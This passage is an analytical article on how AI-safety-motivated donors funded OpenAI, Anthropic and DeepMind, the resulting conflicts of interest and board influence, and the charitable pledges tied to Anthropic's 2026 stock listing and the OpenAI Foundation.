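It also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which companies led the field, and two of those advisers worked for the company it chose. The advisers may well have been right, but a funder in that position needs a second opinion from people who don't stand to gain from its decision.

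Influence over OpenAI was the grant's whole justification, and Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. Moskovitz has since offered little evidence that it did. He said that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes, and that he was unsure how much anyone could legally share. He said only in general terms that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance.

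### Anthropic's first investors

In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor. By then Daniela Amodei had married Karnofsky, who left OpenAI's board that year.

Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard of the plan for Anthropic, and led the company's first funding round of $124 million. Anthropic named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Tallinn was glad to see a company that cared about safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor might make everyone hurry. He didn't take a board seat, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, who was working at Open Philanthropy.

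Anthropic, which then had about 40 staff, raised $580 million in a second round in 2022. Bankman-Fried led the round, and Anthropic listed Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, both board members of his foundation, among the participants. FTX bought about $500 million of shares, which its bankruptcy estate later sold to help repay creditors, so the gain did not go to charity.

| Company | Source of money | Size | Influence that came with it |
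|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Thiel's Founders Fund | About 27% of shares in 2014 | A board seat |
| DeepMind | Tallinn's fund | About 1% of shares | Tallinn sat on the board |
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million grant, 2017 | A board seat for Karnofsky |
| Anthropic | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $124 million, 2021 | Tallinn proposed a director |
| Anthropic | FTX | About $500 million, 2022 | None, because the shares carried no votes |

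The largest purchase therefore came with the least formal power.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

Two of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

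Many people blamed effective altruism for the attempt to remove Altman, but Sutskever later testified about a conflict over Altman's honesty and management style. *AI 141 Give Us the Money*, a 2025 newsletter that discussed the testimony, called efforts to blame AI safety or effective altruism "almost entirely scapegoating". Sutskever's testimony is stronger evidence of his own reasons than of why Toner and McCauley voted as they did.

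Whatever their motives, the directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the decision last. Employees could leave for another company, and without them the board would have had little left to govern. Open Philanthropy had treated a board seat as a good way to influence OpenAI, but the crisis suggests that the seat was less useful than it looked in 2017.

### Did this money speed up AI?

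Critics of these investments and grants make an argument with three premises:

1. Money or people from the AI safety movement were decisive in creating these companies or helping them grow.
2. The companies made AI advance faster than it otherwise would have.
3. The safety the movement gained in return was worth less than the time it lost.

After going back over messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz saw practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more.

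One critic answered that research is a matter of luck, and that money buys more attempts. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. On those figures, a laboratory with $30 million has a 26% chance of success. Another $30 million raises the chance from 63% to 73% for a laboratory that already has $100 million, but adds almost nothing for one that has $1 billion, which is almost certain to succeed anyway. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of up to $1 billion, but pledges aren't cash, so the grant may have mattered more than Moskovitz allows. Moskovitz disliked the comparison. As a director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, he had seen investors pay for research in stages on the strength of much smaller successes.

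Tallinn makes a similar defence of his investment in Anthropic. He says its founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but did not want investors' demand for profit to shape their early strategy. He accepts that having investors known for worrying about AI may have helped the company recruit its first staff. His claim that the founders could have raised the money elsewhere is plausible, because they had built some of the best language models in the world. But if his money was easy to replace, the investment gave him little power to make Anthropic more careful, even though it also did little harm.

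DeepMind is the company where an investor is most likely to have made a difference. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis called Peter Thiel its first "major" investor and said Thiel had never invested outside the United States before, so such money was hard to find. But Thiel wanted technology to move faster, so his investment is weak evidence about whether people who feared AI made a mistake by backing AI companies.

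The premise is stronger for people than for money. Dario Amodei had long-standing ties to effective altruism, and at OpenAI he advanced the language models that became ChatGPT. He had already worked on AI at Baidu and Google, so effective altruism did not bring him into the field. But few people could have done what he did, whereas many investors could have made Tallinn's investment. Leading figures in AI safety also encouraged engineers to join Anthropic.

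Anthropic's growth supports the second premise. In 2021 the company expected to focus on research for the time being. By November 2026 it had 5,300 employees, and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. A competitor of that size gives other companies a reason to hurry. But Tallinn said Anthropic could have released its Claude chatbot much earlier and waited because of safety concerns, and without Anthropic, many of its researchers would presumably have been improving another company's models. Anthropic probably made AI advance faster, but nobody can say by how many months.

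It is hardest to judge whether the safety gained was worth it. In 2023 Tallinn thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, and he praised its method of training models to follow written principles. He also said that his "Plan A failed", and he was not sure that anyone should be building such systems. Anthropic had not signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn has since said he can't see that the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest, which is a much weaker claim than saying his investment made AI safer.

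Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had long worried about AI, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased AI risk, and he expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Refusing kept him free to criticise Anthropic, though it probably did the company no harm.

In 2026 the argument turned to whether employees should leave AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. The following month Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether his advice is right depends on whether the people who stay can change a company's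 decisions or mainly lend it their skills and reputation. There is some evidence that employees have power, since in 2023 OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman within days. But they were acting together to bring back their chief executive, and a few safety researchers who object to a new model have much less power.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

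Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The company and the people who work there have promised shares to good causes in several ways. The table gives the value of each promise at four share prices. The offer price and the 23 November price come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The last column is based on a Fortune report that the shares were about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. Rounding affects some of the totals.

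| Value in billions of dollars | About $59 (last private price) | $83 (offer) | $87.64 (23 November) | About $120 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 50 | 70 | 74 | 102 |
| Shares pledged by employees | 14 | 20 | 21 | 29 |
| Anthropic's match for employees | 33 | 46 | 49 | 67 |
| Founders' pledge | 79 | 112 | 118 | 162 |
| All four | 176 | 249 | 263 | 360 |

The promises cover about three billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $3 billion. Their combined value doubled between the last private sale of shares and early December, although nobody had promised more shares. The two middle rows are the least certain because they depend on TechCrunch's estimate of how much stock employees have pledged.

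The founders' pledge is the largest and the easiest to break. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued at $112 billion at the offer price. But Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its IPO filing, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

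The founders would not lose control by giving away the shares. They hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a company of their own. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), each founder can remain part of that company while keeping only 2% of their original shares. A separate trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, which limits what the founders can do with their votes.

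About half of employees take part in the matching scheme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for every share pledged by newer staff. A pledge of 1,000 shares, worth $83,000 at the offer price, therefore sends $332,000 to charity with the three-to-one match and $166,000 with the one-to-one match. TechCrunch's estimate implies an average match of about 2.3 to one, so most of the pledged stock probably comes from longer-serving employees. Shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that it appeared as a large expense in the accounts Anthropic showed to prospective investors.

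The culture of giving started before the money arrived. In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) repeats a former employee's recollection that an interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes without knowing whether the job depended on it, and resigned before he received any shares.

Most of this money cannot reach charities yet. Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait up to a year, though they can release some shares earlier. Donor-advised funds may then delay the employees' gifts further.

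The Public Benefit Fund is closer to a commitment, because Anthropic has already transferred 846.8 million shares to it, 5% of the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price, which would put the first step at about $124.50 a share, only slightly above the price on 4 December. At $124.50, another 2% would be worth about $42 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company chose to own the fund outright, instead of setting up a charity, so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. The fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. So far Anthropic has only moved shares from one part of the company to another, and it has announced no timetable for spending.

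Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). It has not said how much of that is for AI safety. It says its new public benefit fund might, for example, donate to traditional non-profits or pay groups such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic's other recent gifts include $50 million for charities around San Francisco and $150 million to place young people in non-profits, where they help the staff use AI.

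Some employees will probably give to AI safety. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) described the movement's hopes in August, and staff have reportedly said they will support organisations close to the movement. But animal charities and anti-poverty groups are preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has been arranging to supply many more phones. Even 1% of the employees' shares and the match would give AI safety about $660 million at the offer price, more than Manifund counted from all 13 of its funders in 2025.

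### Moskovitz's stake and the OpenAI Foundation

A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told The New York Times that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally. This answers the suspicion that they fund AI policy to enrich themselves, but their giving is still tied to Anthropic, because the non-profit has more to give away when the shares rise. They have not named the non-profit, and outsiders can't check what it does with the shares.

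Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI was a grant, so it bought no shares. The non-profit that received it is now the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), the foundation's assets were worth about $130 billion in January 2026, more than those of any other American non-profit. Almost all of that was its stake in OpenAI.

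The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the American law that makes most large foundations pay out 5% of their assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, 5% would be $6.5 billion. In December 2025 it announced grants of $40.5 million, about 0.03% of its assets. Don Howard, who runs a Californian foundation, called this "embarrassingly small". The OpenAI Foundation has also promised $25 billion for health and for what it calls "AI resilience", but in January it would not say when it would pay.

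Critics are more worried about who runs OpenAI's foundation. All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board. When Californian health insurers became profit-making companies in the 1990s, the state required them to leave their charitable assets to independent foundations, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thinks OpenAI should have met the same standard. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, sees the connection as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give if the company succeeds. That is true, but a director of both bodies who has to choose between a safer product and a more profitable one can justify the more profitable one by saying that it also funds the charity.

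### When safety work depends on AI companies' success

If a new law made AI safer but cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth from the offer price, the promised shares would lose about $25 billion. That is more than 13 times what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in all of 2026. A safety group campaigning for such a law while expecting money from those shares would have a financial reason to stop, even if nobody at Anthropic asked it to.

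Stock thinks effective altruists are especially likely to fool themselves here, because people who judge actions by their results can often persuade themselves that what suits them is also best for everyone. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that effective altruists think they know better than everyone else where their riches should go. He also points out that the Amodeis now keep their distance from the movement despite their long connection with it. Neither critic gives an example of a safety group that softened its findings to please a donor with AI shares, but such a case would be hard to spot because a group could avoid trouble by studying something else.

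Some evidence supports the donors. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, so a company's financial interest does not always lead it to oppose rules. PICO California, a community group, accepted $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation and said it would remain in a coalition that criticises OpenAI. But OpenAI subpoenaed other members of that coalition as part of a lawsuit, looking for links to Musk, and they regarded the subpoenas as intimidation.

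Tallinn, who invests in AI and spends the proceeds on safety, offers a more ambitious defence. He argues that this approach gives him the most money when AI is advancing fastest and his help is most needed. But AI shares can fall because of high interest rates or trouble at a chip manufacturer, which would leave him with less money even though the systems were no safer. Tallinn concedes that the strategy works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell in time.

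Donors could reduce both problems by selling AI shares early and buying other assets. The coalition that monitors OpenAI wants the OpenAI Foundation to do this in case AI companies are overvalued. Donors who sold would miss any further rise in the shares, but the people they fund could criticise an AI company without wishing for its success. Most of Anthropic's staff will have to wait until spring to sell.
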